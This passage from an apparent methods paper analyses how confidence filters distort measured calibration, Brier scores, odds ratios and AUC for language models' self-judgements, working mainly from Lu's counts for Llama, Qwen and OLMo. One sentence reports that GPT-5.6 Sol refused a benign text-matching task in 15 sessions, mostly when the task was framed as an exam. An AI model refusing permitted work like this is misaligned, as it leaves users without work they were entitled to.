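A common summary of a model's self-judgement is how often the answers it endorses are correct. This figure depends heavily on the proportion of all answers in the sample that are correct.

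Llama's unfiltered mathematics answers make a good example. Llama endorses 50.3% of its correct answers and 26.8% of its wrong ones (calculated from Lu's counts). The odds that an endorsed answer is correct are then

odds among endorsed answers = (correct answers / wrong answers) × (50.3 / 26.8)

The second factor is about 1.88. In Lu's sample, correct and wrong answers are equally common, so the first factor is 1 and the odds are 1.88, which is an accuracy of 65%. Now suppose that only 100 of 1,000 answers are correct and that Llama endorses each kind at the same rate as before. It would endorse about 50 of the correct answers and 241 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 17% of its endorsed answers would be correct. The same calculation for three samples gives:

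| Correct answers in the sample | Accuracy among endorsed answers | Accuracy among rejected answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 7% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 65% | 40% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 94% | 86% | 2.8 |

Endorsement is equally informative in all three rows. The odds ratio stays at 2.8 because the balance of correct and wrong answers multiplies the odds in both groups by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Accuracy among endorsed answers does depend on this balance. In the last row, 94% of endorsed answers are correct, but so are 86% of rejected answers.

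The table holds the two endorsement rates fixed as the balance changes, but they are unlikely to stay fixed. Llama's rates come from questions that it got right on some of eight attempts and wrong on others. It might well endorse a larger share of its correct answers to questions that it always gets right. So the table shows only the effect of the balance, not how Llama would perform on an easier or harder test.

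The same effect distorts comparisons between thresholds, because the filter changes the balance of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy among Llama's endorsed mathematics answers rises from 65.3% without a filter to 69.0% at τ = 0.8, even though the correct share of the sample falls, which lowers the figure. Weighting the filtered sample so that half its answers are correct again gives 75.9%, so the change in balance had hidden more than half of the improvement.

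For Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, the improvement came from a change in the balance of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy among its endorsed answers rises from 55.9% to 58.8% at τ = 0.8, but when correct answers are restored to half the sample, it is 55.5%, slightly lower than before filtering. (All these figures are calculated from Lu's counts.) The counts don't support the conclusion that Qwen's confident endorsements are more trustworthy than its endorsements in general, although a reader shown only the rise to 58.8% could easily draw it. Qwen's odds ratio rose from 3.9 to 4.9 because the rejections that remained were more reliable.

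### When nearly all the ratings are high

Lu's four models all gave low ratings to a fair number of answers. Models that write their confidence as a number often give few low ratings, and a symmetric filter then keeps very few rejected answers.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers on happiness and asked them to match each one to its writer: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The models stated their confidence in each match from 0 to 100.

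| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 |

A symmetric filter at 0.7 counts a match as rejected only if its confidence is 30 or lower. For DeepSeek V4, that is more than 11 standard deviations below the mean. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of any distribution that can lie that far below its mean, here to at most 0.8% of DeepSeek's ratings, or 3 of its 396 matches (calculated from Lee's figures). At least 92% of the ratings would pass on the upper side. Cells B and D would be empty or nearly so, and the symmetric filter would work like a one-sided filter.

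The filter would also keep a larger share of judgements from the less accurate model. DeepSeek's matches were correct 18% to 30% of the time, depending on the prompt, and Claude Fable 5's 69% to 100%. The same inequality shows that a threshold of 0.8 would keep at least 70% of DeepSeek's judgements and at most 27% of Claude's. Lee describes the work as a case study of three texts on one topic, so these accuracies don't indicate how the models perform elsewhere. The example still shows that a filtered sample pooled across models can consist mostly of judgements by the least accurate model.

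In 15 sessions of Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match any of the answers, so there were no judgements to filter. Twelve of those refusals came when the prompt described the texts as part of a community-college biology final. Only 21 sessions with that prompt produced scores.

Low ratings are scarce partly because of how the question works. A model that picks the most likely of three labels should usually give it a probability of at least one third, since otherwise another label would have been a better choice. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore seldom report 30 or lower. Lu's design leaves more room for low ratings because it samples answers at random and asks for the verdict afterwards, so a model may have to judge an answer it would not have chosen as its best guess.

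This can't be the whole explanation, though, because ratings stay high even where models do badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Three of Lu's four models are in that size range, and the ratings from their token scores varied far more, although on different questions. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were to read and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Their ratings rarely fell below 7, even on Greek textbooks, which they judged poorly.

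The ratings also cluster at a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and it answered 79% of those correctly.

With ratings like these, a small change in the threshold can remove a large part of the sample. LLaMA-4-Maverick's most common rating was 90, which it gave to 35.6% of the questions. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 removes all of those answers. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, so the same change would not affect its largest group.

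Dai and Wang also tried scales that started at 20, 40 or 60 instead of 0, and the models kept writing numbers near the top. When ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a 90 becomes 0.90 if the original scale ran from 0 to 100 and 0.75 if it ran from 60 to 100, so a filter at 0.8 would keep it only in the first case.

In the most extreme case, Moon (2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to state better-calibrated confidence. In two of the three training runs, the resulting model stated 29% confidence for nearly all of its answers (98.9% of them in one run and 99.7% in the other). A symmetric filter at 0.70 would keep nearly all of those answers and count them as rejected, while a filter at 0.72 would discard nearly all of them.

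Moon also shows how much the keep rate can differ between two measures of confidence in the same models. Moon studied 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their stated confidence was close to its maximum for most answers, so a one-sided threshold on it would remove little. Moon then took P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true, and recalibrated it by replacing each rating with the accuracy observed at that level on answers with known grades. On average, 46% of the answers passed a one-sided threshold of 0.5 on this measure, 17% passed at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The models were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer all of them, so it makes sense that few answers reached 0.9.

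### How the prompt changes the sample

The filter cuts at fixed values, so anything that moves the ratings also changes which answers survive. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same multiple-choice answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. P(True) averaged 0.158 higher across the six models when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from 0.070 for the larger Qwen3 model to 0.312 for the smaller Gemma 3.

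An increase of 0.158 would lift a rating of 0.60 past the 0.7 threshold, moving the answer into the endorsed group. It would also lift a rating of 0.25 to about 0.41, moving the answer from the rejected group into the middle band. Lu presented answers as the model's own, which on this evidence probably led to more endorsements and fewer confident rejections.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning has a smaller effect. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. Between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, which is only four to nine answers in a sample this small.

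Lu's check with the letters X and Y, described earlier, produced much larger changes. For the MMLU test, Lu showed each model all four options of 400 questions, so 400 of the 1,600 answers were correct and 1,200 were wrong. The models judged them first with Yes and No and then with X and Y, and Lu averaged the results of the two X/Y prompts. The threshold was 0.7 both times. These are the numbers of confident verdicts that disagreed with the answer key:

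| Model | Correct, rejected (Yes/No) | Correct, rejected (X/Y) | Wrong, endorsed (Yes/No) | Wrong, endorsed (X/Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 260 | 189 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 169 | 135 | 75 | 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 13 | 403 | 454 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70 | 4 | 128 | 857 |

OLMo confidently endorsed 128 wrong answers when the options were Yes and No, and 857 when they were X and Y. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number fell from 189 to 32. The high agreement in that check was between confident verdicts from the two X/Y prompts, so it does not show that verdicts from either prompt match those from the Yes/No question. The self-judgement direction still did better than the correctness direction in all 16 comparisons, so Lu's main result held after the change. But the answers behind that result were often different, and the number of confident errors with one pair of options would be a poor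 guide to the number with the other.

### Which questions drop out?

If a model is less certain about hard problems, dropping its uncertain judgements will also leave an easier set of questions. Lu doesn't report how the discarded answers divide by source or difficulty, so readers can't tell from the paper whether this happened.

Which judgements survive could matter a good deal in mathematics, where the questions vary widely. Of the 5,549 problems that Lu gave the models, 61% (calculated from Lu's counts) came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and several hundred came from mathematics competitions. OLMo's 445 surviving answers might be nearly all to word problems, or they might include an unusually large number to competition problems that OLMo judged wrong with high confidence. Each model answered every question eight times, so the share of correct attempts would measure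 how difficult a question was for that model. Comparing that share between the kept and discarded answers would show which is the case.

Before any model judged an answer, Lu had already removed problems that a small model always solved or answered at great length. This left 39% of the GSM8K problems but only 12% of those from MATH, a set of competition problems (both calculated from Lu's counts). The length limit is a likely reason for the difference, since competition problems tend to need longer solutions, but Lu doesn't separate the effects of the two criteria.

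Text length is one sign that the surviving cells contain different kinds of material. Lu compared the combined length of question and answer in the two conflict cells (correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed), for pairs in which both judgements had passed the filter at 0.7. In mathematics, the average lengths differed by 1.2 standard deviations for Llama and 1.1 for OLMo, but there was almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B. Longer problems often take more steps, so the two cells may well differ in difficulty too for Llama and OLMo. Lu does not make the same comparison between the answers that the filter kept and those it removed.

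A confidence threshold can also select for language by accident. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged texts from the English and French editions of Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. It was more accurate on the French texts (94.7% against 88.7%) but less confident about them (a mean rating of 7.6 out of 9 against 8.0). A filter that kept only the highest ratings would probably remove more of the French judgements, even though they were more often right.

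## Does dropping the middle band change calibration?

A symmetric filter removes the middle of the calibration curve and leaves the two ends unchanged. Calibration error can still rise or fall, because it is an average over the curve and the filter changes which parts are included.

Both effects appear in the 100 invented answers introduced earlier, which had a calibration error of 0.105. A threshold of 0.7 removes the answers rated 0.55. The model is still right on 80% of the answers rated 0.9 and 30% of those rated 0.1, but the calibration error rises to 0.143 because the removed ratings were the best calibrated.

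### Why the ends of the curve stay where they are

Let p be the judgement probability. A symmetric filter looks only at p, so it treats all answers with the same p alike, and keeps either all of them or none. Wherever it keeps them, the answers at that rating are the same ones as before, and therefore

P(correct | p, kept) = P(correct | p)

This holds exactly in a sample of any size and requires no assumptions about the model. It also holds for one-sided filters and any other rule that uses only the rating.

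This result is consistent with the finding that filtering changes the mix of subjects and the balance of correct and wrong answers. Both change because the filter removes some ratings entirely, and different kinds of answers are common at different ratings. The filter keeps every answer rated 0.9, whether about film or mathematics, so the mix at that rating doesn't change.

Averages over the curve behave differently. If K is the keep rate, then

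error for all answers = K × error for kept answers + (1 − K) × error for discarded answers

Dropping the middle band raises calibration error if the dropped answers had a smaller average gap between rating and accuracy than the kept ones, and lowers it if they had a larger gap.

Calibration error can fall after filtering, as in this invented case. A model rates 40 answers at 0.95 and gets 38 right, rates 20 at 0.05 and gets 1 right, and rates 40 at 0.6 and gets 16 right. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated at 0.95 and 0.05, but the answers it rates at 0.6 are correct only 40% of the time. The calibration error is 0.08 for all 100 answers and zero after filtering at 0.8. The filter removes the miscalibrated ratings from the sample, but the model would still give them to new answers.

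Dropping the middle band can slightly shift the plotted calibration curve without changing the underlying one, because researchers group ratings into bins. For example, a threshold of 0.7 cuts through a bin that runs from 0.65 to 0.75, and the part that remains may have a different accuracy from the whole bin.

Bins with equal numbers of answers can hide miscalibration after a symmetric filter, because one bin can span the empty middle. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses 12 such bins, which is reasonable for unfiltered ratings. Suppose a bin that spans the gap holds 50 answers rated 0.2, of which 20 are correct, and 50 rated 0.8, of which 30 are correct. Its average rating is 0.5 and its accuracy is 50%, so it adds nothing to the calibration error, even though the ratings on both sides are off by 20 percentage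 points. Binning the two sides separately avoids this.

### A better Brier score without better calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judgement probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. An answer rated 0.9 contributes 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Rating every answer 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

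Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Of the answers it rates p, a share p are correct and contribute (1 − p)² each, while the rest contribute p² each. The average at that rating is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a model is perfectly calibrated, its expected Brier score at a rating of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a rating of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. If its ratings are spread evenly over the whole scale, the average score is 0.167. At τ = 0.8, only ratings of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8 remain, and the average falls to 0.087. The discarded answers have an average score of 0.22.

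The filter nearly halved the Brier score without improving calibration, which already had zero error. The score fell because the filter kept only confident ratings, which are usually close to the outcome when the model is calibrated.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that the Brier score can be split into two parts. The first measures calibration as the squared gap between rating and accuracy, averaged over all answers. The second measures how mixed the outcomes are among answers with the same rating, and it is largest when half of them are correct. In the evenly spread example, the first part is zero with or without the filter, so the whole improvement in the Brier score is in the second.

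In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) describe a case where better calibration did improve the Brier score. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge its own answers to trivia questions, then adjusted the ratings with a curve fitted to 500 other graded answers. On 1,784 answers, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189. The adjustment moved the ratings closer to the observed frequencies but left the answers in the same order, so the AUC stayed at 0.779 and the ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When they trained a separate scorer on graded answers, the AUC rose to 0.852 and the Brier score fell further, to 0.154.

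These comparisons are informative because Terven and colleagues scored every method on the same answers, before applying any threshold. If they had scored each method only on the answers that passed its own filter, a lower Brier score could have meant better ratings or just an easier set of answers.

### Llama's calibration curve in mathematics

Lu doesn't publish a calibration curve, but the subtraction that gave the distribution of ratings also gives a coarse curve if we do it separately for correct and wrong answers. In mathematics, 310 correct and 157 wrong answers from Llama have ratings between 0.7 and 0.8, so Llama was right on 66.4% of the answers in that band. This is the whole curve (all figures calculated from Lu's counts):

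| Judgement probability | Answers | Correct | Midpoint of band | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 2,492 | 30.9% | 0.10 | +20.9 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 662 | 49.4% | 0.25 | +24.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 676 | 57.1% | 0.35 | +22.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 342 | 59.9% | 0.45 | +14.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 637 | 61.4% | 0.55 | +6.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 564 | 62.4% | 0.65 | −2.6 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 467 | 66.4% | 0.75 | −8.6 |
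| 0.8 or more | 948 | 69.0% | 0.90 | −21.0 |

A positive gap means the answers were correct more often than the ratings implied. Accuracy rises with the rating at every step, so the ratings are informative, but accuracy rises much less than the ratings do. Llama's ratings are too low for the answers it rejects and too high for the ones it endorses most strongly. The filter at 0.7 keeps answers rated between 0.2 and 0.3 as confident rejections, even though half of them are correct.

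The gaps are smallest between 0.5 and 0.8 and large at both ends. With each band's midpoint as its rating, the calibration error rises from 0.173 for all answers to 0.187 at τ = 0.6, 0.202 at 0.7 and 0.209 at 0.8. The answers discarded at τ = 0.8 have an average gap of 0.137.

The midpoints are a guess, particularly for the two outer bands, which are wide and contain half the answers. If the ratings in those bands are closer to 0 and 1 than the midpoints are, the calibration error is higher and the increase is steeper. The increase would disappear only if the outer ratings averaged about 0.17 and 0.83, which would require nearly all of them to be close to the threshold.

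The Brier score, however, improves very slightly with the same midpoints, from 0.261 for all of Llama's answers to 0.257 at τ = 0.8. Its calibration part gets worse, rising from 0.035 to 0.044, but the part for mixed outcomes falls by more, from 0.226 to 0.214. A researcher who reported only the Brier score would miss that the ratings in the filtered sample are further from the observed frequencies.

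The same method gives these calibration errors for all eight of Lu's samples:

| Model and subject | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 0.102 | 0.260 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.173 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.164 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.214 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 0.292 | 0.298 |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 0.065 | 0.069 |
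| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.284 | 0.284 |

Dropping the middle band doesn't reduce any of the calibration errors. Six of the changes are about 0.01 or less, which is too small to trust without knowing the ratings within each band. The Qwen figures could not change much because the filter removes so few Qwen answers.

OLMo's increase in error on mathematics is large and doesn't depend on the midpoints. Even if every rating in its outer bands were exactly 0.2 or 0.8, the error would still rise from 0.088 to 0.160. Most of OLMo's ratings were moderate and fairly close to the observed accuracy. The few extreme ones were much less accurate. OLMo was right on 61% of the answers it rated 0.8 or higher, the same as for those it rated between 0.7 and 0.8.

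### What each side of the filter shows

A one-sided filter at 0.8 keeps 948 of Llama's mathematics answers. Their average rating is about 0.9 and 69.0% of them are correct, so Llama is overconfident by about 21 percentage points.

A symmetric filter at 0.8 keeps the same 948 answers along with 2,492 rejected ones. The average rating is about 0.32 and 41.4% of the answers are correct, so on average Llama seems to underrate its answers by 9 points. Llama is still overconfident on the endorsed answers, but this doesn't show in the combined average because the rejected answers outnumber them and have a gap of the same size in the opposite direction.

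Calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, but it also can't show whether a model is overconfident. Reporting the average rating and the accuracy separately for endorsed and rejected answers takes only four numbers and shows the size and direction of the gap in each group.

Overconfidence at the top of the scale matters most when software uses confidence ratings to decide which answers to release. Terven and colleagues applied one-sided thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 to Qwen3-14B's unadjusted ratings. If those ratings had been calibrated, fewer than 35% of the released answers would have been wrong. The actual error rate, with both thresholds combined, was 35.7% on TriviaQA and 70.4% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

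Some of these errors are grading mistakes, because the study counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer. In a check of 150 responses, a human reviewer accepted 40 that the automatic grading had marked wrong. The TriviaQA result is close enough to 35% that grading mistakes could account for the difference. On NQ-Open, about half of the errors would have to be grading mistakes to bring the rate down to 35%.

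After the researchers adjusted the ratings, only 2 of the 2,000 TriviaQA answers passed a threshold of 0.85. So the fixed threshold had been letting through many answers that, judging by the model's record, were less than 85% likely to be correct.

A symmetric filter can also work almost like a one-sided one. Fisch and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which predictions to keep, using a model that estimates a patient's lung cancer risk from a scan. One rule selected predictions by certainty, as the symmetric filter does. It kept mostly patients whose estimated risk was close to zero and left out a disproportionate share of those who later developed cancer.

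Confident predictions are reportedly often, but not always, better calibrated. Lu's counts are an exception. Dropping the middle band tends to reduce calibration error when a model's extreme ratings are its best calibrated, which a researcher can only find out by checking the ratings against the answer key.

### Selecting answers by whether they are correct

The ends of the calibration curve stay fixed only if selection depends on the rating alone. They can move if an answer's correctness also affects its chance of being kept.

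Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated the difference in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*. They were concerned with medical data, where researchers often know the outcome for only some patients. They generated 10,000 cases at a time, with a model whose probabilities were perfectly calibrated, then hid some outcomes according to various rules.

| Outcomes that remain | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration curve |
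|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases, with probabilities near 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases, with probabilities near 0 or 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct |
| All negative cases and half the positive ones | 0.75 | 0.84 | Probabilities look too high |
| All positive cases and half the negative ones | 0.75 | 0.84 | Probabilities look too low |

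Keeping mostly easy cases is a gradual version of the symmetric filter. It made the model look better at telling positive from negative cases but did not change the calibration curve. Selecting cases by outcome left the AUC at 0.84 but made a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

As with the accuracy of endorsed answers, changing the balance of correct and wrong answers multiplies the odds of being correct by the same factor at every rating. That factor is the share of correct answers kept divided by the share of wrong answers kept. For example, if a model is right on 80% of the answers it rates 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. Keeping every wrong answer but only half the correct ones reduces the odds to 2 to 1, so accuracy at that rating drops to 67%.

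Lu makes this kind of selection before applying the confidence filter, by pairing one correct answer with one wrong answer. A question a model got right on seven of eight attempts contributed the same pair of grades as one it got right only once, so the samples don't reflect the model's real success rate.

The balance has a large effect on Llama's curve. The next table reweights Llama's mathematics answers to show how the results would look if correct answers had made up 30% or 70% of the sample. It assumes that the ratings of correct answers, and those of wrong answers, would be distributed as they are now (calculated from Lu's counts, using the same midpoints):

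| | 30% correct | 50% correct (actual) | 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at ratings of 0.2 or less | 16% | 31% | 51% |
| Accuracy at ratings of 0.8 or more | 49% | 69% | 84% |
| Calibration error, τ = 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.173 | 0.284 |
| Calibration error, τ = 0.8 | 0.137 | 0.209 | 0.291 |

If 30% of the answers were correct, Llama's low ratings would look nearly right and its high ratings far too high. If 70% were correct, the high ratings would look fairly good, but half of the answers it firmly rejected would be correct. Going from 30% to 70% correct more than doubles the calibration error, whereas the filter adds at most 0.036 in any column. We can therefore use the counts to see how a filter affects calibration in a given sample, but not to judge how well calibrated Llama is in ordinary use.

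Corbin and colleagues correct for selection by weighting each remaining case by one divided by its probability of being kept. In their simulations, this recovered the right results under every rule. A similar correction might work for Lu's data. If a model got a question right on six of its eight attempts, the correct answer that Lu drew could have a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 2. This would restore the model's usual balance of right and wrong answers for the questions in the sample, but not for those it always got right or always got wrong, which Lu excluded.

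Weights can't restore the middle band, because the filter's probability of keeping those answers is zero. Corbin and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a model advises doctors to skip laboratory tests whose results it can predict confidently. If the doctors follow the advice, only results for the uncertain cases remain, and in a simulation the model's measured AUC fell by up to 20%. They proposed withholding a small share of the alerts at random, such as 5%, and giving the resulting tests more weight. A researcher who wanted to analyse fewer uncertain answers could likewise keep a random 5% of the middle band and count each of those answers 20 times.

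### Selecting on something the rating leaves out

Accuracy at a given rating can also change when a filter uses some other feature of the answer. Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a model that ignores a relevant yes-or-no feature. Suppose half the cases have the feature, and the model's ratings equal the true probability for those cases but are 0.2 too low for the rest. Among cases rated 0.6, 60% of those with the feature and 80% of those without it turn out positive, or 70% overall. If we keep only the cases with the feature, that figure falls to 60% and the model is perfectly calibrated on the remaining cases.

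Fisch and colleagues use "selective calibration" to mean that, among the predictions a system keeps, the share that turn out positive at each rating equals the rating. A symmetric filter can't correct a badly calibrated rating, because it either keeps or discards all the answers at that rating. The researchers instead trained a separate network to recognise cases where the ratings were likely to be inaccurate, using measures such as how unusual the input was. Across their image and cancer tasks, this reduced their main measure of calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with standard rules such as keeping the most confident predictions.

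In the simulations by Corbin and colleagues, selection on observed features did not change the calibration curve because the model already made perfect use of those features. Real models don't use features perfectly, so the result doesn't apply to a filter on something such as answer length or topic. If long answers rated 0.9 are correct less often than short answers with the same rating, removing the long ones will raise the accuracy at 0.9.

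A pair filter keeps an answer only if the model's other answer to the same question also has a confident rating. That other rating may reflect something about the question, such as its difficulty, that the first rating doesn't. Filtering on it could therefore also raise or lower accuracy at a given rating, so the argument for row filters no longer applies.

### Noisy ratings

As earlier examples showed, a model's rating can vary with the wording of the question. This doesn't affect the basic result if researchers use the same rating to filter answers and to measure calibration, because all answers with a given rating are still kept or dropped together. Problems arise when researchers filter on one rating and measure calibration with another, or when they treat a single rating as the model's settled belief.

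Suppose a model has a settled belief of 0.6 in 100 answers and 0.8 in another 100, and these beliefs are perfectly calibrated, so 60 of the first group and 80 of the second are correct. Each time we ask, the rating comes out 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal chances and regardless of whether the answer is correct. On average, the first round of questions gives:

| First rating | Answers | Correct |
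|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 80% |

The highest ratings now look overconfident and the lowest look too cautious, although the underlying beliefs are exactly right. For every answer rated 0.9, the error happened to be upwards.

A filter at 0.8 keeps those 50 answers. If we ask about them again, half will get 0.7 and half 0.9, so their average rating falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Preacher and colleagues found the same movement back towards the middle when they simulated people with extreme test scores.

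The second ratings also give a misleading calibration curve. Among the kept answers, those with a second rating of 0.7 are correct 80% of the time, compared with 70% without the filter. Filtering on the first rating selected answers with a high settled belief, and the second rating alone doesn't contain that information.

Noise of this kind flattens a calibration curve, and Llama's curve is very flat. But the counts come from one Yes/No question per answer, so they can't separate random variation from a consistent tendency to misjudge. Lu's check with the letters X and Y gives some evidence of how stable the ratings are, though only for the multiple-choice questions. The two versions of the prompt ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.917 and 0.975. But a rank correlation doesn't show how far the extreme ratings moved, since they could all shift towards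 0.5 without changing order.

Lu averages the two versions, which reduces the effect of chance errors in either reading, so fewer answers should pass the filter by luck. A researcher could measure the remaining effect by selecting answers with one wording, asking about the same answers with another, and comparing the average ratings on each side of the filter.

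## Why does belief seem to track correctness better after filtering?

A symmetric filter removes the answers on which the endorsed and rejected groups differ least. An answer rated 0.55 counts as endorsed and one rated 0.45 as rejected, but the two are often about equally likely to be correct. Removing such answers usually raises the share of correct answers in the endorsed group and lowers it in the rejected group. The verdicts then seem to track correctness better, although accuracy at each remaining rating has not changed.

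### The effect on a perfectly calibrated model

Take again the perfectly calibrated model whose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After filtering, its endorsed answers have ratings between τ and 1, which average (1 + τ)/2. Because the model is calibrated, this is also the share of them that are correct. For rejected answers, the share is (1 − τ)/2. The gap between the two shares is therefore τ itself, and the odds ratio is

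odds ratio = [(1 + τ) / (1 − τ)]²

The AUC of the ratings, for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, works out at (2 + τ)/3.

| Threshold | Answers kept | Endorsed answers correct | Rejected answers correct | Odds ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 25% | 9 | 0.833 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 16 | 0.867 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 85% | 15% | 32 | 0.900 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 90% | 10% | 81 | 0.933 |
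| 0.9 | 20% | 95% | 5% | 361 | 0.967 |

All five rows describe the same model and the same ratings. The AUC rises because, after filtering, a larger share of the remaining pairs have one rating near each end of the scale, and such pairs are easy to order correctly.

The odds ratio rises only if accuracy increases with the rating on at least one side of the scale. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct at every rating above 0.5, and 30% at every rating below it. The odds ratio is then 5.4 at any threshold, because answers rated just above 0.5 are correct as often as answers rated near 1.

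### Odds ratios in Lu's data

In all eight of Lu's samples, the odds ratio rises with each increase in the threshold. The table's accuracy gap is the share of endorsed answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct, in percentage points. All figures are calculated from Lu's counts.

| Model and subject | Odds ratio, τ = 0.5 | Odds ratio, τ = 0.7 | Odds ratio, τ = 0.8 | Accuracy gap, τ = 0.5 | Accuracy gap, τ = 0.8 |
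|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 32 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 30 | 36 |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 18 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 25 | 38 |
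| OLMo-3-7B, films | 6.4 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 43 | 66 |

Among the 979 mathematics answers that Llama rated between 0.4 and 0.6, the odds ratio is only 1.06, so its verdicts barely predict correctness there. Removing these and all other answers rated between 0.2 and 0.8 raises accuracy from 65% to 69% among endorsed answers and lowers it from 40% to 31% among rejected ones, so most of the wider gap comes from the rejected answers.

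The number of answers removed matters less than how their accuracy compares with that of the answers kept. For OLMo in mathematics, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes two thirds of the remaining answers but barely changes the odds ratio, because on each side, the discarded answers are about as accurate as those kept. For OLMo's film answers, the same step removes only 31% but raises the odds ratio from 13.6 to 23.2. OLMo's accuracy on films rises with its rating, from 16% at ratings of 0.2 or less to 82% at ratings of 0.8 or more.

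Using the same threshold for two models can also create a difference between them. On film questions, OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same odds ratio without a filter (6.4 and 6.5), but at τ = 0.8, OLMo's is 23.2 and Qwen's is 8.5. Most of this apparent difference arises because the threshold keeps 86% of Qwen's answers but only 46% of OLMo's. At τ = 0.6, the filter keeps 83% of OLMo's answers, and OLMo's odds ratio is 8.9, close to Qwen's 8.5 at τ = 0.8.

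One measure of association, the AUC of the bare yes-or-no verdict, does not improve in every sample. It averages the share of correct answers that the model endorses and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, it rises in six of the samples, for example from 0.618 to 0.657 for Llama in mathematics and from 0.717 to 0.817 for OLMo on films. It falls slightly in the other two, from 0.596 to 0.593 for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics and from 0.602 to 0.598 for Qwen2.5-14B on films. Among the answers kept in the Qwen2.5-7B mathematics sample, the model endorses more of the correct ones (94%, up from 91%) but rejects fewer of the wrong ones (25%, down from 28%).

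The published counts don't include the order of ratings within each group, so they can't show how the AUC of the ratings themselves changes. For Llama in mathematics at τ = 0.8, both ratings fall on the same side of the scale in more than half of the possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.92.

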